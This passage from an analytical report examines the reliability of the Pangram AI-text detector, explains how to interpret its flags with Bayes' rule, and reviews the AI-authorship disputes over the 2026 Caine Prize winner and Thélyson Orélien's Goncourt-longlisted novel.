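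Epoch AI then had three language models write passages on matching subjects. Pangram detected all 297 passages written from a short, basic prompt. When the models were told to imitate a particular author's style, Pangram missed 30 of 297, but only one of the 30 misses was fiction.

Epoch AI found no false positives and very few misses in fiction, but 165 passages are too few to confirm a false positive rate as low as 1 in 10,000. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 passage in 200 would still have a 44 per cent chance of flagging none of the 165. The passages also came from only 33 writers, with five passages each, and a detector that misclassifies one passage by a writer may well misclassify the rest.

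*I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) describes a test on LessWrong, a discussion site that uses Pangram to screen submissions. Ruby chose 1,226 passages by 658 authors, all from before 2020, because they seemed likely to fool the detector. Pangram flagged none of them.

*Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026), however, reports that Pangram flagged 44 per cent of Herman Melville's novel as AI when a consultant submitted it in blocks. This result is so far from those of every other test that someone should repeat it before it is given much weight. Nineteenth-century prose in arbitrary blocks is also an odd input for a detector, though a prize jury might test an unusual novel in a similar way.

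| Tester | Version of Pangram | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company (Masrour and colleagues) | 3.3 | 0.01% of 10,495 long creative pieces | 0.23% of 41,940 creative pieces |
| The company (Glickenhaus and colleagues) | 4 | 0.0041% of 1,000,000 web texts | 0.34% of about 520,000 texts |
| Jabarian and Imas | 2025 | Almost none (medium and long passages) | Almost none (medium and long passages) |
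| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 from basic prompts; 30 of 297 in an author's style |
| Ruby | November 2026 | 0 of 1,226 | Not tested |

Pangram does worse on some other material. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that it missed 13 to 20 per cent of AI-generated scientific abstracts. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 caught only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs. People can also disguise machine text, so a "human" verdict does not prove that a person wrote a story.

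Two detectors often disagree about the same text, as they did about "The Serpent in the Grove". *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero called 108 of them human. Among 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, GPTZero flagged only 10 as AI. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right. But since it is fairly common for a second detector to call a text human after Pangram has labelled it as AI, such a result is weak evidence that Pangram made a mistake.

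### Edited, mixed and translated text

Most of these tests used texts that were entirely human or entirely machine-made. Many writers who use a chatbot produce a mixture of the two, which the detector classifies much less reliably. In December 2026 Spero warned on X that many users seemed to think Pangram was perfectly accurate. *Pangram CEO: one false positive in 10,000 human texts, but only 65.17% of mixed texts right* (Song, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that the software classed only 65 per cent of mixed texts correctly in the company's own tests. It called almost 28 per cent of them human and about 7 per cent fully AI-generated.

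Spero conceded that Pangram may overstate how much of a text comes from AI, but said these cases are the hardest to judge because people easily underestimate how much AI has shaped their final text. That may be true in some cases, but it is a convenient argument for a company whose customers complain about high scores. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes in *Interpreting Pangram* that anyone who has used a language model as a writing assistant has probably seen Pangram score the result as 100 per cent AI when it didn't feel that way to them.

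In the test on scientific abstracts, Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64 per cent of them after a language model had lightly edited them. It flagged 80 per cent of the lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The study counted any score of at least 0.5 as a flag, and in Pangram 3.3 a score between 0.5 and 0.75 means "moderately AI-assisted", so many of these flags may not have meant that AI wrote the whole abstract. A jury that treats every flag alike would not distinguish a writer who used AI for light editing from one who had AI write the whole story.

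Marta, the invented writer who asked a chatbot to tighten her draft, might therefore see her story labelled human, mixed or entirely AI. Pangram would be less likely to flag it if she had taken only ideas from the chatbot, because the software responds to wording. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Pangram 4.1 correctly classified 96 per cent of texts that combined human prose with AI's ideas.

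Juries should also be wary of the "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram labeled very few of them "AI", but the false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as a sign of AI use.

Translated stories are even harder to judge. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* points out that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations among the material the software is not meant to judge. A high score for a machine-translated story may therefore be correct about the English wording but misleading about who wrote the original.

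### Non-native English and other languages

The belief that detectors discriminate against non-native writers of English goes back to a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University. They ran several detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and found that the detectors consistently misclassified such writing as AI-generated. This is probably because learners use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their prose more predictable, and a detector based on predictability mistakes it for AI writing.

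Liang's team did not test Pangram, which was not yet available. Emi and Spero later ran it on the same 91 essays and it flagged none, while an updated GPTZero still flagged 7.7 per cent. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and about five (0.09 per cent) of 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. These are the company's figures, and its training pool contained 165,000 other texts by English learners. But outside researchers have mostly found similar results. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives in non-native English writing.

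This evidence only partly addresses the prize disputes, because an exam essay by a language student has little in common with a short story by a Trinidadian or Zimbabwean author, who may have spoken English since childhood. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) openly sides with Pangram but reports a closer test by another blogger, Cremieux. He ran the detector on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024, and it flagged none. The articles are not fiction, but the result shows that Pangram does not routinely flag published prose by African writers. A test of this size could still miss occasional false positives confined to one literary style.

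The published figures for languages other than English come mainly from the company. In 2024 it reported accuracy of 98.5 to 99.3 per cent on three sets of French texts. For Pangram 4, Utomo lists 14 false positives among nearly a million human texts in 104 languages. The software missed 5.3 per cent of AI text in Urdu and 3.2 per cent in Persian, compared with 0.34 per cent in English.

### What a flag means: Bayes' rule

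Pangram's false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags as AI-generated. The share of flagged texts that are human also depends on how many of the texts were AI-generated to begin with. The moderator of an online community for romance readers was therefore wrong to write in VeryFinePrint (2026), in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, that if the false positive rate really is 1 in 10,000, a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human.

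Bayes' rule connects the two. It starts from the prior probability, which is how likely it was that a text was AI-generated before the detector's result was known:

probability that a flagged text is AI-generated = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that the detector catches. If 500 of 10,000 stories (5 per cent) are AI-generated, a detector with a 95 per cent detection rate flags 475 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it also flags about one of the 9,500 human stories (0.95 on average). The probability that a flagged story is AI-generated is then 475 ÷ 475.95, or 99.8 per cent.

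If the false positive rate is 1 in 100, the detector wrongly flags 95 human stories. The probability that a flagged story is AI-generated then falls to 475 ÷ 570, or about 83 per cent, so one flagged story in six is human-written. The table shows how this probability changes with the prior, with the detection rate held at 95 per cent.

| Prior probability | False positive rate 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
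|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.6% | 49.0% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.0% |

The share of entries that are AI-generated hardly affects how reliable a flag is when the detector's false positive rate is very low, but it matters a great deal when the rate is 1 in 100. At that rate, if AI-generated entries are rare, a flagged story is about as likely to be human-written as AI-generated.

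If an organiser screened all 7,806 stories entered for the 2026 Commonwealth prize and every one was written by a human, the detector would wrongly flag about 0.8 of them at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and 78 at a rate of 1 in 100. Even at the lower rate, there would be a 54 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. An organiser who automatically rejected flagged entries could therefore expect to wrongly disqualify someone about once every year or two. If 5 per cent of the entries, or about 390, were AI-generated, the detector would miss about 20 of them.

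These calculations are illustrative and don't establish whether any author used AI. Nobody knows how many prize entries are AI-generated, so the 5 per cent figure is an assumption. A reader's suspicion doesn't justify a much higher prior if it rests on the same features of the prose that triggered the detector. The formula also treats every story as either human-written or AI-generated, so it has no category for Marta's edited draft.

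The false positive rate is the most doubtful number because it is an average over many kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of other detectors, found that false positives clustered on particular websites and were more common than benchmarks had suggested. Similarly, a detector could be wrong about 1 text in 10,000 overall and still be wrong about most stories by one author whose writing habits resemble a chatbot's. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026), a newsletter post about the Caine accusation, discusses this step from a tool's average accuracy to its result for a single text. An accused writer would need the rate for stories like theirs, which the large benchmarks do not provide.

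### What a test of past winners can show

One way to try to estimate that rate more closely is to test a prize's earlier winners. *The Atlantic* defended its article on the Caine Prize by telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners 100 per cent human. Those stories are at least the right kind of text, because they are literary stories by African writers that had impressed a jury.

But 25 stories are too few to show that the false positive rate for such stories is very low. If the rate were 11 per cent, the chance of all 25 human stories passing would still be about 5 per cent (0.89²⁵). The usual statistical standard rules out only rates that would produce the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time, so the test shows that the rate is below about 11 per cent, which is consistent with both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20.

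If 5 per cent of stories were AI-generated and the detector wrongly flagged 11 per cent of human-written ones, a flagged story would have only about a 31 per cent chance of being AI-generated. That false positive rate is the highest consistent with the results for the 25 past winners alone, and the other tests make it unlikely.

The test is better at ruling out a large bias. If Pangram wrongly flagged one in five stories of this kind, all 25 would pass only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The roughly 55 Commonwealth winners from 2012 to 2022 narrow the rate further, to below about 5 per cent.

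Both results are weaker evidence if Pangram trained on the past winners as examples of human writing. The same problem may affect most tests that use published writing from before ChatGPT, including those by Epoch AI and LessWrong. It is less likely to affect the company's tests on texts that it kept out of training.

A prize could get a larger sample and avoid this doubt by testing unpublished entries from before November 2022. These are the right kind of writing, almost certainly human, and unlikely to be in any training set. If Pangram flagged none of 3,000 such stories, its false positive rate for them would be below about 0.1 per cent. The organisers would first need the writers' consent, which was the obstacle for the Commonwealth Foundation.

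## The Caine Prize: an accusation in The Atlantic and a forensic review

Consent to testing is less of an obstacle at the Caine Prize for African Writing, because every story it considers has already been published, but the organisers did not run the 2026 entries through a detector. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees and is editor-at-large at the publisher Canongate Books, told the BBC that writers vouched for the originality of their work. When a journalist tested the winning story in October, the trustees had to work out how its author had written it more than a year earlier.

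### The prize and the story

Africa 95, a charity registered in England and Wales, administers the prize. The winner receives £10,000, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Winner of AI Allegations After Forensic Review*. NPR puts the prize at $13,000, the same sum converted to dollars. *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives $10,000, probably the British figure with the wrong currency sign.

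On 6 October 2026 the prize went to Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a 37-year-old Zimbabwean, for "The Blue Fighter". He told NPR that he hadn't really expected to win and had been happy just to be shortlisted, because of the recognition it brings.

The story is about Tinashe, a boy whose family lives in suburban Harare. His father gives up a civil service job and becomes obsessed with exotic fish and their tanks. Hyperinflation has already hit Zimbabwe, and the hobby pushes the family further into financial trouble. *The Shallow Tales Review* published the story in 2025, and the full text is on the prize's website, so anyone can test it.

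### Vara's case

Wakatama heard about the allegation on Friday 9 October. Two days later *The Atlantic* published Vauhini Vara's article, *Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI*.

Vara called the story "maudlin and full of tired tropes", according to allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026), and wrote that its narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot", which was "probably not coincidental". On the BBC radio programme *Front Row*, she said the story kept using sentences that deny one thing to assert another, which she considers common in AI-generated prose. Her example was a description of the mother, who acts "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation of someone" who had long expected the moment. She also noticed a lot of metaphors.

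Critics had complained of the same habits in "The Serpent in the Grove". These habits are weak evidence of AI generation in both cases because human writers have them too.

Pangram's result was stronger evidence. According to ABC News, the detector flagged everything except an excerpt from another author's poem. This slightly supports the result, because an error affecting the whole document would have caused the poem to be flagged too. But verse is so unlike prose that a detector could easily be right about the poem and wrong about the rest.

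Vara also tested earlier Caine winners, and Pangram rated them all as 100 per cent human. *The Atlantic* later gave the number as 25, which is enough to make a large bias unlikely but too few to establish a very low error rate. She then tested a 2021 story by Kundizeza, from before ChatGPT, and Pangram rated that as 100 per cent human too. Vara thought the older story was really good, and so different in tone that it was as if someone else had written it.

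The 2021 story is the most useful comparison, because it suggests that Pangram does not generally misclassify Kundizeza's writing. However, Vara's remark about the tone weakens the comparison. If Kundizeza's style changed so much, a correct result for the old story is weak evidence that Pangram classifies the new one correctly.

Kundizeza argued that a change of style should not cast doubt on his authorship. He wrote that writers "don't produce work from a single fixed template" and may improve substantially in five years or more. That is true of many writers. Any stories he wrote in the years between would show whether his style changed gradually or suddenly.

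Vara cited Pangram's own research and a recent paper from the Free University of Brussels as evidence that the detector was reliable. The Brussels researchers found no case in which Pangram or two other detectors wrongly flagged English writing by non-native speakers. Vara conceded that no detector would be right every time. The Brussels researchers recommend treating such tools "as an initial flag for further investigation".

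### Should the magazine have waited?

The trustees investigated only after the article had appeared. Wakatama told the BBC she was shocked that *The Atlantic* had not waited for a full investigation. She wished it had looked for human evidence alongside Pangram's score before "tainting the prize and tainting this winner". She opposed treating AI as "a final arbiter", though not using it to check entries. She also said that Pangram was "not yet tested", but outside researchers had already tested it several times.

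*The Atlantic* defended its decision in an email to NPR. The magazine said it did not take such a suggestion about a professional writer lightly, but that, given the detector's results for this story and the earlier winners, it was in the public interest "to raise the possibility that the Pangram analysis is correct".

This is a reasonable defence of asking the question. The story was public, other writers compete for the prize, and the trustees opened their review on the day the article came out. They might not have opened one without it. But the article also steered readers towards a conclusion, both in its headline, which said that a prizewinner "seems to be AI", and in its remark that the narrator's resemblance to a chatbot is probably no coincidence.

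The timing also limited what the article could contain. Wakatama heard of the allegation two days before *The Atlantic* published it, whereas the review took a month. The magazine would have had to hold the article for weeks to report on the drafts as well as the score. That would have kept a strong result from readers, but it would have spared the author a month under suspicion if the drafts supported him.

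### Kundizeza's denial

Kundizeza told NPR that he first thought the accusation was a misunderstanding he could easily clear up. Then he began to worry that it would derail his career, because the article's tone was so damning.

He posted a statement on X late on Tuesday 13 October. He called the story "entirely my own work" and said, "I did not use generative AI to write it". According to the statement, as allAfrica reproduces it, the story had "a concrete, documented history" that began at a writers' residency in Ghana. There he came across "my father's hands", a poem by the South African writer Vangile Gantsho about her father's obsession with building fish tanks. He said the poem inspired him to write about his own family, including his father's decision to leave accountancy and the hardship that followed.

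Kundizeza had told the BBC much the same the day after he won. He said that his father had quit his job as an accountant to grow tomatoes, and that the story drew on both writers' fathers and on his own life around 2002, when Zimbabwe's economic troubles began. That interview took place four days before the article appeared, so he did not make up this account in reply to Vara.

His account explains where the plot came from, but the accusation is about the sentences. A writer can take every event in a story from life and still have a chatbot write it, so Gantsho's poem and the tomatoes don't show whether Kundizeza wrote the story himself. They are more useful as leads, because other people can confirm when he was working on the story and what he told them about it.

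He also argued that he had no motive, because he had not written the story to enter and win the Caine Prize, and nobody could count on winning it. This answers a charge of deliberate fraud against the prize, but it is weak evidence about how he wrote the story, since people use chatbots for many kinds of writing without expecting to win anything.

Defending the prose is harder still. CNN's *An impossible argument to win* (2026), about being told that AI wrote your story, is aptly titled. Pangram gives no reasons that Kundizeza could dispute. He could explain why the mother acts with resignation and not anger, but an attentive reader could come up with a similar explanation, so his would not prove that he wrote the sentence, even if it were true. He told NPR that anyone who argues against a detector's score comes across as "anti-tech".

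### What the review examined

The review ran from 11 October to 11 November, led by Susi Owusu, the prize's interim director. Wakatama told NPR that the organisers had called in experts from their own ranks and from outside. In the statement on the Caine Prize website, the trustees describe the evidence, which falls into four parts:

1. **Interviews.** The reviewers questioned Kundizeza, the 2026 judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*. The judges could explain why they chose the story but had no direct knowledge of who wrote it. The magazine was in a better position, because its staff knew what text they had received and when.
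2. **Documents.** Kundizeza and the publisher both supplied records of how the story had developed over time.
3. **File metadata.** An independent investigator in cyber security and digital forensics analysed the metadata of the drafts. Metadata is the information that a file carries about itself, such as when someone created it and last saved it. Kundizeza had made four separate Word documents as drafts before the final submission, which the trustees say represented "up to 27 hours of writing/editing".
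4. **The timeline.** Kundizeza had the idea in April 2025 and finished the story in June 2025, after considerable communication with the poet who had inspired it.

The dates are probably the strongest evidence. Kundizeza finished the story more than a year before anyone accused him, when he had little reason to fake a history for it. People can alter the dates on their own files, which is a good reason to have a forensic specialist examine them. Messages to a poet or a manuscript sent to a magazine are much harder to fake, because the recipients have their own copies.

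The 27 hours are less informative than they sound. NPR reported a total of 27 hours, but the trustees wrote "up to" 27, which makes it a maximum, and did not explain how the investigator arrived at it. If the figure comes from the editing time that Word stores in each file, it measures roughly how long the documents were open. Marta, the invented writer who spent two weeks repairing a chatbot's draft, could easily have recorded as many hours.

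The content of the drafts would be more informative. If the first was rough and incomplete, and its sentences changed gradually over the next three, a person probably composed them. A complete and polished first draft would be harder to interpret, because some people compose in their heads or on paper before they type. The trustees have not published the drafts or described how they differ.

The steps do not include a detector, and the trustees stated that detectors "alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship". The Authors Guild, the main professional organisation for published writers in the United States, similarly warns against accusing a writer based only on detectors, because "even the best are not always accurate", as quoted by NPR.

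But the trustees could have run Pangram on all four drafts and weighed the results alongside other evidence. If the early drafts had scored as human and the last as AI, the trustees would have known to ask what happened in the final revision. If all four had scored as AI, the accusation may have been true, or Pangram may have misclassified Kundizeza's current style. The trustees would have needed his permission to run the test, because the drafts belonged to him.

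The Caine trustees have given a fuller account of their review than the Commonwealth Foundation did. They named the person in charge, had an outside specialist examine the files, and published dates and numbers. But it was still an internal review, with the same conflict of interest as the Foundation's. Wakatama had also criticised the article and Pangram on the radio before Kundizeza had sent in his drafts. She had not announced a verdict on the story, but as chair she would have looked more impartial if she had stayed silent until November.

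### What "no evidence" means

According to the Caine Prize statement, the review "found no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI". The trustees decided to let the award stand and considered the matter closed.

That finding falls short of proof that Kundizeza wrote every sentence, although Wakatama said in the same announcement that "the evidence is clear". News reports mostly said "cleared", as in allAfrica's *Author Simbarashe Kundizeza Cleared of AI Allegations* (2026), which reposts an article by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The word describes the decision fairly but the finding less exactly, because the value of finding no evidence depends on how likely the reviewers were to find any that existed.

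The review had a reasonable chance of finding signs of a problem, such as missing drafts, dates that contradicted Kundizeza's account, or conflicting recollections from Gantsho and the magazine. The published findings mention none of these. But ordinary metadata does not record where a sentence came from, so a file can have genuine dates even if AI wrote the text. Without the investigator's report, nobody outside the prize can tell whether the analysis went beyond dates and editing times.

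The trustees also did not say whether they had looked into lighter use of AI, such as having a chatbot correct the grammar. Their finding concerns how the story was "produced". Kundizeza called the story entirely his own work, so his denial seems to cover lighter use too.

If the review reached the right conclusion, Pangram misclassified almost an entire story. One such mistake would not refute the company's reported average error rate of 1 in 10,000. But the Commonwealth Foundation also confirmed three winners whom Pangram had flagged. If both organisers are right, Pangram was wrong about four of the two prizes' six winning stories in 2026. That would be practically impossible at the reported rate, so its error rate for recent prize fiction would have to be far higher.

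That could happen if Pangram had trained on the older winners, making them easier to classify, or if some writers' prose had become more like a chatbot's as people read more machine-written text. One or more of the reviews may also have missed something. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right for any particular author. If "The Blue Fighter" is a false positive, its drafts would help Pangram retrain the software.

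### Who accepted the result

Kundizeza told the Associated Press that he was "relieved" by the decision but thought the affair "was not necessary in the first place" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). He later told NPR that the decision was "a huge relief and small measure of vindication". On 19 November, the African literature site Brittle Paper published an interview with him, *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza on Weathering the AI Controversy* (2026), whose full title adds that he was "Reclaiming His Caine Prize Moment".

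Many of his supporters had backed him without a review. Joe Ruzvidzo, a Zimbabwean novelist, said in October that he stood by Kundizeza. Nhlandla Duba, a Zimbabwean linguist who researches English literature at the University of Pretoria, wrote on X that the story "sounds human", according to ABC News. Duba may know the setting and its English better than Vara does, but both Duba's comment and Vara's remark about the narrator's personality were based on how the story reads. Other defenders, including Wakatama, objected to the accusation as racist.

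In the reply that NPR published on 5 December, more than three weeks after the trustees' decision, *The Atlantic* still gave Pangram's results as its reason for raising the possibility of AI use. The quoted part does not address the drafts, the investigator or the correspondence with the poet. Kundizeza said that other people were also "holding on to that Pangram and doubling down".

Their position is easier to understand given that outsiders can check only one side's evidence. Anyone can paste "The Blue Fighter" into Pangram and see the score. The evidence on the other side consists of four drafts, a forensic report, interviews and messages to a poet, which outsiders know of only from the trustees' summary. The announcement also doesn't name the investigator or explain the "risk management framework" that the trustees say guided the review.

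Kundizeza may have good reasons for not wanting strangers to examine his unfinished work, and Gantsho's messages belong partly to her. But the trustees could probably publish the forensic report's method and main findings, with private details removed, without releasing any of the drafts. Other specialists could then judge how much the metadata proves.

The prize has since introduced new rules on AI for 2027. The trustees said they planned to present Kundizeza with the award in Zimbabwe before the end of the year.

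## The Prix du Roman Fnac and the Goncourt: a novel dropped from a longlist

*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), by the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, was dropped from the Goncourt longlist. Orélien then lost his Quebec publisher because of his working files. In the same autumn, Simbarashe Kundizeza's working files helped him keep his prize.

Les Éditions du Boréal published the book in Quebec and Grasset in France. Its hero, Jonas Dorléon, leaves Haiti through the Dominican Republic, as Orélien did after the 2010 earthquake. The novel was one of the successes of the French autumn season. In *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA*, an article for the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, Bock (2026) recalls that critics, book buyers and prize juries all liked it.

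### An accusation on the day of the award

An anonymous account on X called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Denounce your Claude", after the chatbot) claimed that AI had written almost all of Orélien's novel. According to Dancey-Downs, the accusation appeared on the day he won the Prix du Roman Fnac. Orélien dates the start of the affair to 21 September.

Samuel Fitoussi, an essayist and columnist for the newspaper *Le Figaro*, later admitted belonging to the "collective project" that ran the account, after media reports had presented him as an outsider. The other members have stayed anonymous. Fitoussi said that the group wanted to defend human writing, and that neither Orélien's politics nor the novel's subject had played any part. These details come from the French news digest Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), which also covers the evidence then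 available.

Most of that evidence came from Pangram. Max Spero, the company's co-founder, said there was no doubt that the novel contained AI text, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that the software's analysis was statistical and left some uncertainty. The software's published accuracy figures for French are good, but they come mainly from the company.

Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, said she had suspected AI before she used any detector. She had noticed repeated turns of phrase, a rhythm of threes and a very uniform style. The rhythm of threes is as weak a clue here as it was in "The Serpent in the Grove". Uniformity may be a better clue in a novel than in a short story, because few people write hundreds of pages without their style drifting, but an editor can also make a manuscript uniform.

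Orélien immediately denied the charge. He alleged a smear campaign and pointed to his Caribbean literary heritage, and both publishers supported him, according to *Face aux dérives de l'IA* (2026), from the Quebec radio station Planète 100.3. A literary tradition could explain rhythm and repetition. Someone could test that explanation by running the detector on French-language Caribbean novels from before 2022, much as Vauhini Vara did with the earlier Caine winners.

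### Four days at the Académie Goncourt

The Académie Goncourt hesitated at first. Its president, the novelist Philippe Claudel, urged great caution and said he always gave people the benefit of the doubt, according to *L’écrivain Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir utilisé une IA*, published by the public broadcaster franceinfo. On 24 September the novel was still under consideration and the Académie was asking Orélien for an explanation, while Grasset dismissed the story as fake news, according to *El Goncourt mantiene como finalista a una novela de IA* (2026), published by the Spanish news site Qué!.

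The next day, four days after the accusation, the Academy removed the book from its list of sixteen. In a communiqué quoted by Yaktu, the Academy called the novel "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence". It said it wanted to protect the prize's integrity and promote literature written by women and men.

Claudel explained the decision four weeks later in an RTL radio interview, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). His main argument, quoted in the title, was that everything pointed the same way whichever detector one used. He also cited revelations of plagiarism.

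Agreement between detectors is stronger evidence when they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 1 human-written novel in 100. Both will flag the same human novel 1 time in 10,000 if their errors are unrelated, but 1 time in 100 if they always misjudge the same books. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two, because detectors all respond to the surface of the prose. Even so, this agreement was stronger evidence than the critics of "The Serpent in the Grove" had, since two other detectors had rated that story as human.

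Unlike the organisers of the two English-language prizes, the Academy had no award to withdraw. Its jury had to choose one of sixteen novels and could drop any of them because of a doubt or for no reason.

The Academy could have dropped the novel quietly. It was due to announce a shorter list eleven days later, on 6 October, and nobody expects it to explain why a book fails to reach the second round. By acting early and giving its reason, it turned a doubt about a candidate into a public judgement on how he had written his book. However, French news sites were already covering the row widely, and leaving the book off the shorter list without comment might have looked as if the Academy had reached the same judgement but was afraid to say so.

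Some critics thought the Academy's evidence did not justify its decision. In *Un chemin vers l’impossible*, an essay in the literary review *Collateral*, Mouliès (2026) objected that the reason for the exclusion had not yet been established, and described a far-right campaign with openly racist overtones around the affair. At that point, nobody outside the novelist's circle was known to have examined any drafts.

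Other organisers followed the Academy or had already acted. The Strasbourg Espoir CIC prize suspended the novel's candidacy, and the Estrie book fair in Quebec withdrew Orélien's title of guest of honour and cancelled his two events. Readers were less troubled. Several hundred people came to hear him at a festival in Manosque, in the south of France, and applauded. By the end of September, the novel had sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, and sales peaked after the accusations, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* ("If the book is good, who cares", 2026). Some of those buyers may have wanted to judge the prose for themselves.

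### Orélien's account and the old plagiarism

*Thélyson Orélien répond enfin à la controverse entourant son roman* (Nolin, 2026) reproduces a long statement that Orélien sent to the media on 13 October. He wrote that he began the novel at a corner of a table in Laval, near Montreal, in the autumn of 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, when he learned of his mother's death. He said he then cut scenes, reworked passages and changed characters.

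He called the accusation "a calumny and a heresy". He said he had used "tools" here and there for research, particularly on foreign idioms, but that neither the sentences of the book nor the order of the story came from a machine. In the statement, he didn't name the tools or say whether they were chatbots, although Dancey-Downs understood him to mean AI.

The dates are the most important part of his account, because a 300-page draft from 2019 would be about three years older than ChatGPT. If Orélien still has that draft and its date can be confirmed, others could compare it with the printed book and count the sentences that survived. A large overlap would refute the charge that AI wrote nearly all of the novel, regardless of any detector's result. If few sentences survived, it would remain unclear how the draft was rewritten. Orélien offered no such comparison in his statement and wrote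 that he had nothing to prove to his accusers.

In the same statement he apologised without reservation for plagiarism. After the AI accusation, Canadian journalists had gone back to texts he had published more than ten years earlier. Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, found that one of them, which had won an award, repeated sentences from a 1960 book almost word for word. Orélien admitted putting his name to texts that were not his, and mentioned that he admired *Le Matin des magiciens* by Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier. He wrote that he had been in his early twenties when he left Haiti, and in too much of a hurry, but argued that a youthful error could not serve as proof against a novel begun in 2017.

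He is right that the old plagiarism proves nothing about this book, but it is still relevant. A writer's history affects the prior probability of chatbot use and, unlike a reader's hunch, does not depend on the style that set the detector off. Nobody has studied whether writers who once copied are more likely to use chatbots ten years later, so it is unclear how much the plagiarism should raise that probability. It was also useful to the Academy because Claudel could cite it as a reason to distrust the author even if the detectors were wrong, though it concerned other texts.

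### What Boréal found in the working files

Boréal changed its position several times within a month. It first backed Orélien, then suspended promotion of the novel for the sake of his well-being and said that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegations. On 14 October it conceded that it had only the author's word for the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, the day it arrived. Fragasso-Marquis (2026), in *Utilisation de l'IA*, quotes the statement at length. Boréal argued that a publisher has to stand by its authors and does not have to demand proof from them. It said that the book would stay in the shops and that readers could decide what place to give it on their shelves.

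Boréal had worked with Orélien for about a year by then, but any assurance it gave a jury about the novel would still have depended on the author's word.

A week later, Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien. On 21 October it announced that new evidence, confirmed in the previous few days, pointed to the use of AI "in the writing process". Orélien had assured the publisher several times that he had never used AI to create the novel. Boréal will not reprint the book or publish any others by him, according to *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), a news agency report carried by the Swiss regional broadcaster La Télé.

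Boréal found the new evidence through the kind of inquiry it had said a publisher need not make. It gathered all the working versions of the novel and commissioned a thorough outside analysis. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Nacer, 2026) quotes the publisher as saying that the analysis found "traces of AI tags in the metadata". The French word for the tags, *balises*, usually means the hidden markup that tells a program how to display a text.

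Such traces can get into a file when someone copies text from a web page into a word processor, because invisible formatting sometimes comes with the words and some of it may remain in the document. A chatbot can also export a finished document, and the metadata may then identify the software that made it. Unlike a detector's score, these traces don't depend on style, so ornate prose, a Caribbean literary tradition or a heavy-handed editor cannot produce them by accident.

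But a tag shows that text passed through a program, not who wrote it. Marta, the invented writer with the story about a ferry mechanic, might paste the chatbot's twenty names for the ferry into her notes and delete nineteen. She might paste her own chapter into the chatbot, have it correct the spelling and paste the result back. Or she might paste in a chapter that the chatbot wrote. All three could leave similar tags in her file, while retyping the chatbot's chapter by hand would leave none.

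For this reason, Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, an article for the technology site Clubic, called the traces an important new element that did not yet show precisely what the AI had done. Boréal's phrase "used in the writing process" is just as vague, since it could mean anything from a list of idioms to whole chapters, and the publisher did not say how much AI was used.

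In a novel, the range between those two is very wide. If a chatbot wrote a twentieth of an 80,000-word book, its share would be 4,000 words, more than the whole of "The Serpent in the Grove", but most people would still say that the author wrote the book. To narrow the range, an examiner would need to know which versions contain tags, whether the tags cluster in a few places or run through every chapter, and whether the text around them survived into print. The examiner would also need to know whether the tagged files came from the author or from someone who edited the manuscript. An analyst with all the versions could answer much of this, so Boréal may know more than it has announced.

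The tags could be consistent with Orélien's statement of 13 October if the tools he used for research were chatbots and he pasted some of their answers into his drafts. They are harder to reconcile with the assurances that Boréal says he gave. The publisher seems to have based its decision on that contradiction, so it did not need to establish how much of the novel was AI-generated.

Boréal's finding deserves some weight because Boréal announced it against its own interest, unlike the Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine trustees with their verdicts. It stopped reprinting one of the most talked-about novels of the season. But by late October, after the plagiarism and a month of bad headlines, it also had a reputation to protect, which gave it a reason to distance itself from the book. Like the other two organisations, it has asked the public to trust a summary of the files.

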